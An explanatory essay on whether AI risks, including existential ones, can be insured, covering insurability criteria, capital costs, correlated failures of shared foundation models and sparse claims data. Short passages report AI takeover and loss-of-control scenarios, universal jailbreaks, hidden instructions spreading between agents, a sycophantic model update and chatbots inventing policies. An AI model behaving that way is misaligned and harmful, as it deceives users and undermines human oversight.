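# Whether AI systems will pose uninsurable risks, including existential risks, and what experts say

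## What does it mean to call a risk from AI uninsurable?

An uninsurable risk is one for which no insurer will sell adequate cover at a price that buyers will pay. Insurance scholars have asked whether terrorism, pandemics, cyberattacks and climate change fit that description, and they now ask the same about artificial intelligence (AI). The possible losses from AI vary enormously in size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the common failures of AI agents, the case of an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honor. The largest losses would come from disasters that no company could pay for and, at the extreme, from human extinction.

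Cristian Trout wrote in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that, according to many experts, "AI systems will sooner or later pose uninsurable risks, including existential risks". Trout, then an independent researcher, presented the paper as a poster at a workshop on generative AI and law at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. For the claim to be right, insurance must fail against certain losses, which depends on capital, arithmetic and contracts. A good number of experts must also think that AI could cause such losses, and judging that requires looking at what they have said and how much they know.

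An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers, used the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A societal-scale catastrophe is a disaster that humanity survives, with direct losses of tens of billions of dollars or far more. Trout and colleagues set the threshold there because they expect private insurers to bear losses up to the low tens of billions, under strain, and very little beyond that. The attacks of September 11, 2001 meet this threshold, since they cost about $56 billion in lives and property, in 2026 dollars.

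Insurers call a loss catastrophic from some hundreds of millions of dollars upward, while people in AI policy often reserve the word for something much larger. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) puts extinction under the heading "Societal-scale risks". The difference between extinction and a catastrophe that people survive matters a great deal for insurance, because survival leaves claimants to compensate, a tax base, and years in which to pay off the debt.

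### How insurance works

Insurance lets people pay a small, certain sum each year in place of a large, uncertain one. Suppose 10,000 households each own a $300,000 house with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being destroyed by fire in any given year. A household on its own has an expected loss of $300 a year (the chance multiplied by the damage), but it will actually lose either nothing or $300,000. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results vary from the average, is about $9,500.

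If the fires strike independently, an insurer that covers all 10,000 households can expect about ten fires a year, give or take three. The expected loss per household is still $300, but the standard deviation of the average loss falls to about $95. By the law of large numbers, the average loss tends to get closer to the expected loss as an insurer pools more independent risks. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of policies, so pooling 10,000 policies divides it by 100.

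The premium must cover three things: the expected loss, here $300; the insurer's costs of selling policies and handling claims, say $100; and a return to the investors whose capital helps pay claims in a bad year. Twenty or more fires will occur in roughly one year out of 300. To pay for twenty, the insurer needs $3 million on top of the $3 million it collects for expected losses. If investors want a 10 percent annual return on that extra $3 million, each household owes another $30, and the premium comes to $430.

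If all 10,000 houses were instead in one dry valley, where a single wildfire would burn every one of them once in 1,000 years, each household's expected loss would still be $300. But the insurer would need about $3 billion of capital instead of $3 million. At the same rate of return, the charge for that capital alone would be about $30,000 a year per household, a tenth of what the house is worth, and nobody would buy the insurance. Insurers call the risk that one event triggers claims on many policies at once accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers price AI cover as the expected loss plus an extra charge for accumulation.

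An insurer with customers in the valley can protect itself, up to a point, by buying its own insurance, known as reinsurance. A reinsurer pools the risk of fire in the valley with the risks of earthquakes in Japan and storms in Florida. Because these disasters are largely unrelated, the law of large numbers works again for the reinsurer. But reinsurers have limited capital, and if an event strikes many countries and many kinds of business together, they have no unrelated risks to pool it with.

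Customers also make premiums harder to calculate, because they know things the insurer does not and because cover can change how they act. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance. If everyone is charged the same price, careful firms see that they are being overcharged and stay away. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, and it grows with the amount of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the remedies insurers use. Insurers leave part of each loss with the customer, set premiums by individual risk, monitor behavior, demand safety measures as a condition of cover, and refuse claims from customers who break the terms. Leaving part of the loss with customers works even when the insurer cannot see how careful they are, because they still pay for part of any carelessness.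 The other remedies require the insurer to have information about the customer's risk or conduct.

### The conditions a risk should meet

In 1982 Baruch Berliner set out eight criteria of insurability, which scholars have since applied to a series of new risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to six. It combines Berliner's average loss and loss exposure into a single test of whether anyone can assess the risk, treats cover limits as part of a bounded maximum loss, and deals with public policy mainly under intentional acts. It also adds independence of losses, which Berliner's list does not include by name. This criterion suits AI because many companies buy the technology from the same few suppliers.

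The table gives an everyday example of each condition and the scores that Leung and colleagues assign to two AI risks. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many companies build their products.

| Condition | Everyday example | Hallucination | Failure of a shared foundation model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
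| The loss happens by chance | A pipe bursts; slow rust would not count | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate odds and severity | Decades of claims show how often cars collide | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | A burglary in one town makes none likelier in the next | Met | Violated |
| The maximum loss has a bound | A house fire costs at most the house and its contents | Met | Violated |
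| The premium suits both sides | A family pays $430 to protect $300,000; nobody pays $400 to protect a $500 bicycle | Met | Violated |
| Nobody causes the loss on purpose | A driver who steers his car off a cliff for the money gets nothing | Met | Met |

The risk from a shared AI model gets failing scores for insurability because, when the model goes wrong, every company that relies on it can suffer losses at the same time. The number of such companies keeps growing, so the worst case has no clear ceiling. Leung and colleagues judge that a premium high enough to cover it would be more than customers would plausibly pay.

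The finding that hallucination meets every criterion for insurability deserves some caution. Leung and colleagues count pricing as feasible because several insurers quote a price, but they also report that no AI policy in their sample has a published claims history. So "insurable" here means that insurers are willing to try covering the risk, but not yet that they have priced it correctly.

These conditions are also matters of degree. Trout and colleagues describe insurability as a spectrum that depends heavily on an insurer's appetite for risk, and an insurer can move a risk along it by redesigning the contract. A policy that pays at most $10 million caps the insurer's loss even if the liability is unbounded, but the customer bears the rest. The definition of an uninsurable risk therefore has to include the word *adequate*, because a company that could owe $5 billion and holds a $10 million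 policy is insured only in a formal sense.

### Four meanings of "uninsurable"

People use the word for at least four situations, and arguments about AI go wrong when a speaker slides from one to another.

In the loosest sense, a risk is uninsurable if insurers do not currently cover it. For example, some insurers of architects and engineers now exclude claims over AI-generated drawings and specifications. Leung and colleagues classify such exclusions as a choice about how to arrange the market, since other insurers cover many of the risks that one excludes. An exclusion like this is weak evidence about the risk itself, and the insurer can reverse it at the next renewal.

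A stronger claim is that private firms cannot cover the risk at a price buyers would accept. One example is the risk from a shared foundation model. Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions and found no public product that covers losses accumulating across many policyholders at once. The obstacle is the cost of capital, which may be lower for a government because it can tax, borrow and spread a loss over decades. Trout's 2024 paper cites two American precedents: public reinsurance for terrorism and public indemnities for nuclear plant operators.

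Some losses would be too large even for a government to cover. A government's ability to pay depends on taxpayers, a currency and a working treasury, so a loss that the United States could finance might bankrupt a small state. AI could in theory cause a loss that no state could pay for. Bengio and colleagues describe future AI systems that exploit security flaws to control the computers behind banking, supply chains, militaries and governments. If people survived such a takeover but could never reverse it, no one could pay their claims. Trout writes more generally, in a footnote, that governments too are judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning that they could not pay the damages they would owe.

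Human extinction is uninsurable in principle because no claimant would remain to receive a payment, however much money the insurer had. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they think insuring smaller disasters correlated with it might help control the risk.

In 2024, Trout seems to have used "uninsurable" to mean beyond the reach of private insurers. The paper's title refers to insuring the uninsurable, which would otherwise be a contradiction. Trout also writes that governments have historically stepped in for uninsurable risks that are not existential, and proposes a compulsory government indemnity program for AI developers. But the words "including existential risks" extend the term to losses that no government could pay either. Trout does not hold that AI as a whole is uninsurable. In the 2026 report, Trout and colleagues argue that companies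 could buy cover for AI agents with limits in the billions by 2030, if insurers cooperate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells such cover, and so has an interest in that forecast.

### What the cited experts addressed

In the body of the 2024 paper, Trout cites two sources for the claim about "many experts", the survey by Grace and colleagues and the article by Bengio and colleagues, but neither is about insurance.

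Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked how soon machines would manage various tasks, how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of human power. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. None of the questions reported in the main text are about insurance or the financial cost of a disaster. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether respondents found a scenario alarming because it was likely or because it would be terrible, and an underwriter needs separate estimates of likelihood and severity.

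Bengio and 24 co-authors, most of them AI researchers, present an argument that isn't based on a poll. They warn that people may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that this could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". They want the law to hold developers and owners accountable for harms that they could reasonably foresee and prevent, but they don't discuss who would have the money to pay. Their comments on testing bear indirectly on insurability. They call rigorous risk assessment for the most advanced AI systems an "open challenge" and say that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

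The experts warned of the danger, and Trout inferred that it is uninsurable. For extinction the inference is safe, because no extinction risk is insurable at any probability. Anyone who grants AI even a tiny chance of ending humanity therefore grants that it poses an uninsurable risk. A researcher who puts the chance at 5 percent agrees that AI poses an existential risk while thinking humanity will very likely survive, so the remaining dispute is over how large the probability is. For societal-scale catastrophes the inference needs more argument, since insurers, alone or together with a government, can afford to cover some terrible disasters.

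That work calls for four kinds of evidence. One is evidence of how likely such catastrophes are, which comes from surveys, forecasters and arguments about how AI might escape control. But likelihood alone does little to show whether a risk is insurable. Life insurers can profitably cover death, which is certain, because their customers die at different times and the payouts are fixed in advance.

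Whether a loss would be too large to insure is a separate question, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of it. Answering it requires estimating the damage in dollars and comparing that with the capital that insurers and reinsurers could lose without failing.

Losses can be harder to insure when they are correlated, even if the total is the same. A large insurance market can routinely handle $20 billion of damage spread across thousands of unrelated lawsuits over ten years. If one faulty model caused the same damage in one afternoon, insurers would have to find the money all at once, and reinsurers would face claims from many of their clients for the same event.

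A risk may also be uninsurable because no one can measure it. Past claims are a weaker guide than usual because AI changes so quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Insurers would therefore have to rely on expert judgment, and disagreement among experts directly affects the price. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10. The expected-loss part of the premium would be $10 million a year by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. An insurer that cannot tell who is right will either charge something near the higher figure, which few customers would pay, or decline to quote.

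## How large a loss from AI could private insurers pay?

Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, based on the biggest buyers of property and casualty insurance, which covers damaged property and legal liability for harm to others. Airlines and nuclear operators hold the largest single policies, worth in the low billions of dollars, and some companies combine several policies. Trout puts the highest totals at "certainly no greater than $20 billion". This ceiling is rough because the evidence is thin (the websites of two aviation insurance firms and a study of nuclear cover).

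The $20 billion is less than 2 percent of the surplus held by American property and casualty insurers, which is about $1.1 trillion. Surplus means assets beyond what the insurers already owe. But the same surplus backs the policies on every insured house, car, factory and hospital in the country. Insurers collect about $0.9 trillion a year in premiums, and Trout estimates that if they charge 2 or 3 percent of the sum covered, the limits on all their policies add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion, or 27 to 41 times the surplus. (In the main text Trout guesses no more than about ten times, but the arithmetic in the footnote gives a higher figure.) Insurers can promise this much because they never expect all their customers to claim at once. An insurer that spent its whole surplus on one disaster would have no surplus left to back its other policies.

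Trout and colleagues set the threshold for a societal-scale catastrophe at $50 billion in total losses from one event, however many companies it hits. They expect limited private cover below that threshold and "virtually none" above it. If a faulty model caused $50 million of insured damage at each of 1,000 companies, the total would reach $50 billion, even though each company's loss was far below the $20 billion ceiling.

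Trout and colleagues call their $50 billion threshold a rule of thumb. It is more accurately a forecast of how much insurers will risk on a danger they understand poorly. It can't be the most they are able to pay, since $50 billion is only about 4.5 percent of American insurers' surplus.

 Natural disasters offer a way to check whether that forecast is reasonable.

### Why insurers can pay more for storms and fires

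Natural disasters cost insurers $107 billion in 2025 and $141 billion in 2024, according to *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026), an annual tally by Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer. Two fires in Los Angeles accounted for $40 billion of the 2025 total and are among the ten costliest insured natural disasters in the institute's records. An insured AI loss of $50 billion would therefore be large enough to rank in the top ten. The institute still describes 2025 as relatively benign for insurers, because no major hurricane struck the United States.

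Losses could be much higher in a peak year. The institute puts the chance of one at 10 percent and estimates that it would cost insurers about $320 billion in 2026. Swissinfo's *Natural disasters* (2026) reports that Swiss Re estimates insurers' losses for the first half of the year at $42 billion, the lowest for a first half since 2020, but on average 58 percent of a year's losses come in the second half.

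Property insurers can pay these sums partly because the losses come from many separate disasters. The $107 billion in 2025 came from 190 disasters in different places, and a quiet hurricane season helped reinsurers offset heavy fire losses early in the year. The losses are also small compared with premiums. Insured losses from all disasters, including man-made ones, came to $120 billion in 2025, or 4.8 percent of property premiums worldwide.

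Insurers also plan for these losses in advance. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* reports that a sample of large reinsurers has budgeted about $21 billion for natural disasters in 2026, equivalent to about $105 billion for the whole industry. They can budget because they have models that simulate thousands of storms and earthquakes, including ones worse than any on record. Verisk, which builds such models, puts the average yearly insured loss at $171 billion, while Swiss Re Institute's long-term trend points to $148 billion for 2026. The three industry-wide figures measure slightly different things, but the largest is less than twice the smallest. For AI, Trout and colleagues are still urging the industry to develop catastrophe scenarios.

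Insurers are keen to cover the AI industry's buildings, whose risks are more familiar. *2026's calm cat year is luck, not a trend* (Recamara, 2026) reports a Swiss Re projection that data centers could bring in about $91 billion of premiums by the end of the decade. Around 40 percent of American data center capacity is in areas with a significant to very high risk of tornadoes, a hazard insurers already know well.

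### Three past disasters as yardsticks

Trout and colleagues compare possible AI catastrophes with three events. They put the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world, below the $50 billion line, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the COVID-19 pandemic above it. The totals depend heavily on which costs one counts.

| Event | Narrower count | Broader count |
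| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike outage | $5.4 billion in direct losses at Fortune 500 companies | Some tens of billions in losses across the United States |
| September 11 attacks | $42 billion in property, or $56 billion with the value of lives lost | About $150 billion with lost economic output |
| COVID-19 | No breakdown | About $20 trillion in American losses |

The amounts for September 11 and COVID-19 are in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks caused less than $50 billion in property damage, but the total is three times as large when lost output is included. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a "fear factor" that changed how consumers behaved. An ordinary property policy pays for a destroyed building, but it doesn't cover the business that an airline or a hotel across the country loses because people are afraid to travel.

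The economic cost of a disaster is a poor guide to what insurers would owe. Insurers have covered natural disasters for centuries, yet they bore only about 49 percent of the $220 billion in economic losses from them in 2025, and that was a record share. An AI disaster that cost the economy $100 billion might cost insurers $50 billion, or $5 billion if most policies excluded it. With those exclusions, victims would have to look elsewhere for the rest of the money.

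By any measure, a loss as large as COVID-19's is more than private insurers could pay. The pandemic cost $20 trillion, about 18 times the surplus of American property and casualty insurers. Paying even a twentieth of that cost, or $1 trillion, would have used up nearly all of their surplus.

Trout and colleagues think AI could cause losses anywhere in this range. They compare the failure of a major AI supplier to the CrowdStrike outage, and they expect disasters such as AI-enabled bioterrorism to cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. They also warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce American economic output by several trillion dollars over five years, if insurers withdrew cover, investors fled and companies stopped adopting AI. That estimate relies on earlier studies of cyberattacks, including one on the power grid, and assumes that an AI catastrophe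 would unfold similarly.

### The price of keeping $500 billion ready

Even if insurers could find the money for a very large loss, they would have to charge for keeping it available, on top of the expected cost of the loss. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $500 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected cost is $0.5 billion a year, which the AI industry could probably afford if the premium covered nothing else.

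But the insurer must be able to pay $500 billion in the year the disaster happens, which could be the first. Suppose it raises the whole sum from investors and keeps it in safe assets. The investors could lose everything, so they want a return of, say, 8 percent a year on top of what the safe assets earn. That costs $40 billion a year. Adding the expected loss brings the annual premium to $40.5 billion, about 80 times the expected loss. That would equal 4.5 percent of what Americans now pay for property and casualty insurance.

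In general, if *p* is the yearly chance of the loss, *L* its size, *r* the extra return that investors want and *K* the capital, then

premium = *pL* + *rK*.

When the insurer holds the full amount, *K* equals *L*, and the premium is 1 + *r*/*p* times the expected cost. This ratio does not depend on the size of the loss. The premium for a $5 million loss with the same odds would also be about 80 times the expected cost if the insurer had to set aside the full $5 million for it alone. The ratio rises as the loss becomes less likely. At odds of 1 in 100, the premium would be 9 times the expected cost, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 801 times.

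An insurer could charge less by holding less capital, but its promise to pay would then be less reliable. Trout and colleagues note that regulators typically require enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss. An insurer whose only risk was this 1-in-1,000 disaster could meet that requirement with no capital at all, but it would be unable to pay if the disaster happened.

Diversification is a better way to bring the price down, because the same capital can stand behind several risks. Imagine that the insurer covers ten unrelated disasters, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $500 billion. The chance that two or more happen in the same year is about 1 in 22,000, so a single fund of $500 billion will almost always be enough. Each customer pays a tenth of the $40 billion charge, and the premium falls to $4.5 billion, or 9 times the expected cost. With a hundred such disasters the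 premium falls to $0.9 billion, less than twice the expected cost, and the chance of two in one year is still slightly below 1 in 200. (The insurer would have to refill the fund about once a decade.)

No insurer or reinsurer has a hundred unrelated $500 billion risks to pool. The AI disaster in this example would cost more than all the world's natural disasters in Swiss Re Institute's peak year. Reinsurers can, however, take small slices of the risk. One that already covers hurricanes and earthquakes might add $1 billion of AI risk without needing much more capital, because a terrible hurricane season and an AI disaster are unlikely to coincide. If fifty reinsurers did the same, they would provide $50 billion of cover. To reach $500 billion, each would have to take on $10 billion, and many would then have too much AI risk for the rest of their business to balance.

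An AI disaster could also shrink insurers' capital. Trout and colleagues point out that since ChatGPT launched, the leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If a disaster caused AI shares to crash, insurers would lose money on their investments just as the claims came in, which doesn't usually happen after a hurricane in Florida.

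### When rare losses dominate

The benefits of diversification also depend on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, enormous events make up much of the total. Suppose that AI systems cause a $1 billion loss once in 10 years, a $10 billion loss once in 100 years, a $100 billion loss once in 1,000 years and a $1 trillion loss once in 10,000 years. Each size of loss adds $100 million a year to the expected cost, for a total of $400 million. But an insurer with ten years of records will probably have seen no loss larger than $1 billion. If it had seen one loss of that size, it would estimate the expected cost at $100 million a year, a quarter of the true figure.

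Pooling works badly on such losses even when they are independent. Mathematicians often describe heavy tails with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*<sup>α</sup>. The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. If α is above 2, pooling 10,000 policies still divides the typical variation in the average loss by about 100, as it does for house fires. If α is 1.5, pooling divides the variation by only about 22. At 1, which matches the example above with an endless series of ever larger losses, pooling has no benefit, and below 1 it increases the variation. Trout and colleagues describe this last case as one in which a single loss can dwarf everything else the insurer covers, so each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums.

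Real losses have an upper bound, and low enough policy limits cap what the insurer pays, so pooling works again. But when losses are heavy-tailed, a large part of the total is above those limits and falls on customers or the people they have harmed.

Whether AI losses follow this pattern is still uncertain. Trout and colleagues find that publicly known incidents grew much more slowly than AI use between 2023 and 2025, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. They warn, however, that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But the worst cases have become more expensive. The example from 2022 was a refund policy invented by an airline's chatbot. By 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which the company blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

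Fewer incidents and costlier extremes are what we would expect if the tail of the loss distribution were getting heavier. But a few lawsuits are too little data to establish the tail's shape, and a $50 million loss is only a thousandth of a $50 billion one. The case for much larger losses depends more on what new models can do. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with that ability could damage thousands of companies at once, so insurers might face their first very large claim without a series of medium-sized ones beforehand as a warning.

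## Why are shared AI failures hard to pool and price?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80 percent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one supplier's model could lead to claims from thousands of companies at once. A home insurer can limit its wildfire losses by selling policies in many valleys. But Si (2026), in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, points out that spreading policies across regions and industries doesn't work in the same way when companies everywhere run functionally identical AI.

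Selling several kinds of insurance may not help either, because a single AI failure could trigger claims under several types of policy at once, according to an industry report described in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, thinks insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but doubts that they can price a supplier's mistake that affects many companies.

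### What a small correlation does to a large pool

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million, and the insurer will very rarely pay more than $130 million.

Now suppose the claims are correlated. Correlation runs from 0, when one customer's claim tells the insurer nothing about another's, to 1, when they always claim together. With *n* policies, a standard deviation of *s* for each one and the same correlation *ρ* between every pair,

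standard deviation of the total = *s* × √(*n*[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

In this example, *s* is about $99,500. A correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation of the total from $10 million to about $223 million, more than twice the expected cost. The increase is large because 10,000 policies form about 50 million pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

A correlation of 0.05 sounds slight. It means that if one customer claims, the chance that any other customer also claims rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. But selling more policies no longer solves the problem:

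| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if correlation is 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $1 million | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $223 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $100 million | $22 billion |

As the pool grows, the standard deviation falls from about 100 percent of the expected cost to 1 percent if claims are independent, but it never falls below about 220 percent if they are correlated.

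A correlation of 0.05 could come from a model failure that happens once in 100 years and causes 23 percent of customers to claim. The insurer pays about $2.3 billion in that year. In the other 99 years, it pays about $78 million a year, and the claims look independent. The insurer has an 82 percent chance of getting through its first 20 years without such a failure. Until one happened, an insurer that charged enough to cover the true average of $100 million a year would appear from its own records to be overcharging.

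### How one failure could reach many companies

A supplier's update can make a model worse. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found that the model reinforced users' delusions. A supplier can also retire or abruptly withdraw a model, forcing many businesses to switch at the same time.

Many companies use the same cloud providers and applications, as well as the same models. Trout and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce.

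Some weaknesses affect models from all suppliers. Researchers have demonstrated "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get around the safeguards of many models. They have also demonstrated hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another. Losses could also become correlated if courts expanded liability for AI, because the expected cost of every liability policy would rise at once. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

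AI agents could cause a shared failure by interacting, even if none of them has a serious defect. Trout and colleagues compare this to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other's sales and drive prices down. In one experiment, two agents targeted by the same scam each correctly judged it to be fake, but then relied on each other's agreement instead of checking. They became too confident in the safety of the system they were overseeing.

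Trout and colleagues also give reasons to expect failures to be less correlated than the market shares suggest. Each supplier offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. Suppliers have fixed flaws quickly.

The backups work best against an outage, which everyone notices. They are less useful when a model stays online and gives plausible but wrong answers, because a company won't switch until it discovers the errors. Trout and colleagues say elsewhere in their report that agents often fail silently. A second supplier also doesn't protect a company against a court ruling that applies to both suppliers.

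So far, no attack on a weakness shared by all models has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect it to grow quickly as companies give agents more important work.

### Checking the verdict against the six conditions

Leung and colleagues conclude that the failure of a shared foundation model meets two of their six conditions for insurability, partly meets one and violates three. Several of those scores are debatable.

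They count the condition of chance as met because nobody can predict when a failure will happen and customers don't choose it. That is fair for customers but less convincing for a supplier that wants to insure itself, since some failures follow from the supplier's own decisions, such as OpenAI's deliberate change to GPT-4o or the retirement of a model.

Shared AI failures only partly meet the requirement that insurers can estimate the odds and severity of losses. Suppliers publish outage records and reports on what went wrong, but Leung and colleagues concede that the data are sparse. Even this assessment may be generous, because outage records show how long a service was down, while insurers need to know how much customers lost. A model that gives bad answers while staying online may never appear in the records.

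The independence condition fails even if a shared failure affects only some customers. In the example above, a failure that affected 23 percent of customers once a century was enough to stop pooling from working. Leung and colleagues go further and write that every customer of the failed model faces the conditions for an insurance claim at the same time. This overstates the problem, because companies use different versions and safeguards, and many would suffer no loss.

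Their argument that the maximum loss is unbounded is weaker, because an insurer decides how many policies to sell and how much each one can pay. The insurer in the example could never owe more than $10 billion. Leung and colleagues accept this reasoning for hallucinations, treating the policy limit as a cap on the loss.

Leung and colleagues give no calculation to show that the premium would be too high, and whether it is depends on the figures assumed. If the insurer in the example keeps an extra $2.2 billion available and its investors want an 8 percent annual return on it, the premium for $1 million of cover is about $27,600, compared with an expected loss of $10,000. Some companies might pay that, but far fewer would pay for cover against a rarer failure that hit most customers.

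Finally, insurance creates some moral hazard because customers control how much they depend on a supplier. They can pay for a backup or require a person to approve large payments, and insurance gives them less reason to spend money on either. Leung and colleagues consider moral hazard a minor problem because customers don't control what suppliers do. But they also list using several suppliers as a way to reduce the risk, which implies that customers have some influence over it.

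Berliner's original criteria include information asymmetry, where one side of the contract knows more than the other. Leung and colleagues don't score it separately, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers it the most fundamental problem. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, a group of insurance companies, in which generative AI failed three of nine Berliner criteria outright: maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry.

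Leung and colleagues say it would count against their view of shared failures if a large supplier failed, many customers lost money, and the insurance market carried on without much disruption. This isn't a very good test, because insurers might already have excluded such failures from their policies. They would then have little to pay, however strongly the losses were correlated.

### Too little data, and old data

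Insurers have very few past AI claims to study. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, two specialists in AI cover, had each been selling it for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 but doesn't publish separate loss figures for that business.

Correlation makes the shortage of data worse, because customers who share a model don't provide separate evidence. An insurer estimating the average loss from one year's claims learns about as much from 10,000 policies whose losses have a pairwise correlation of 0.05 as from 20 independent policies.

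Public reports of AI incidents are a poor substitute for claims data. According to Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026), analysts at Verisk found that about 77 percent of the AI incidents reported in 2025 had a potential insurance impact, but that figure doesn't show whether any insurer would have had to pay, or how much.

The reports also miss some kinds of loss. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that examined 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found no cases of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes and its training data goes out of date, although insurers were advertising cover for it. Drift may rarely do serious harm, or people may not think a slow decline is worth reporting.

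Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in his paper "Understanding AI risk". Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that he found annual growth of 29.7 to 62.2 percent, depending on the database. After five years, the slower rate would multiply the number of incidents by almost 4 and the faster one by about 11.

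Eling warns against reading any of these rates as an actuarial estimate of losses. The counts also grow because more people use AI, reporting habits change and the databases expand their coverage. In data from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, he found that physical harm was more than twice as common among systems without human oversight as among fully supervised ones. That difference alone doesn't justify an insurance discount for supervision, because the comparison is descriptive and the unsupervised systems may do more dangerous work.

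He thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited costs, along with some liability claims and cyberattacks that use AI. He considers failures across many organizations, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme scenarios with little history much harder to insure. An earlier white paper by Privcore reached a similar view. It sorted the harms of generative AI by the number, size and correlation of claims, and warned that many expensive, highly correlated claims might be uninsurable.

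Even good records would soon be out of date. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles every four months, it grows eightfold over a one-year policy and 64-fold during a two-year lawsuit. The insurer would then be learning from a claim about a system that few customers still used. But companies also rebuild much of their AI software every few months, so a hidden defect has less time to accumulate claims than a toxic chemical does.

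### What the customer knows and the insurer doesn't

CSIS says insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Underwriters may also be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different questions, and good underwriters may have picked better-run customers, so the gap is weaker evidence of overoptimism than it first appears.

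For shared failures, the insurer's customer often lacks the important information too. A company can answer all the insurer's questions honestly without knowing how its supplier trained the model or what the next update will change. The insurer would need to learn this from the developer, which may not be its customer.

There is some evidence of adverse selection. In a survey of businesses, the Geneva Association (2025) found more interest in AI cover among heavy users of generative AI and companies that had already had serious incidents. Heavy users may simply have more to insure, which insurers can handle by charging according to use. Differences in care are harder for insurers to see. For example, researchers got very different results from leading models of similar ability when they tried to extract copyrighted text, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards.

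Insurance can also change how people outside the contract behave. Criminals who use AI to extort money have more reason to attack companies whose insurers will pay. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

### Can tests replace past claims?

Trout and colleagues think insurers can price much of the risk by testing each customer's AI system. Their formula multiplies the average cost of an incident by the probability of an incident per use and the amount of use, then adjusts for the system's design, the industry, accumulation risk and profit. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, helps insurers estimate how bad an incident could be, and tests under normal conditions help them estimate how often one will happen.

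Suppose a customer-service agent handles a million requests a year and makes a mistake once in every 100,000, at an average cost of $2,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. An insurer that ran 10,000 tests would probably see no mistakes. But at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result is consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would cost $600,000 a year. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the insurer would need about 300,000 tests without a mistake. It could automate many of them, which is an advantage over physical tests such as crashing cars or burning houses.

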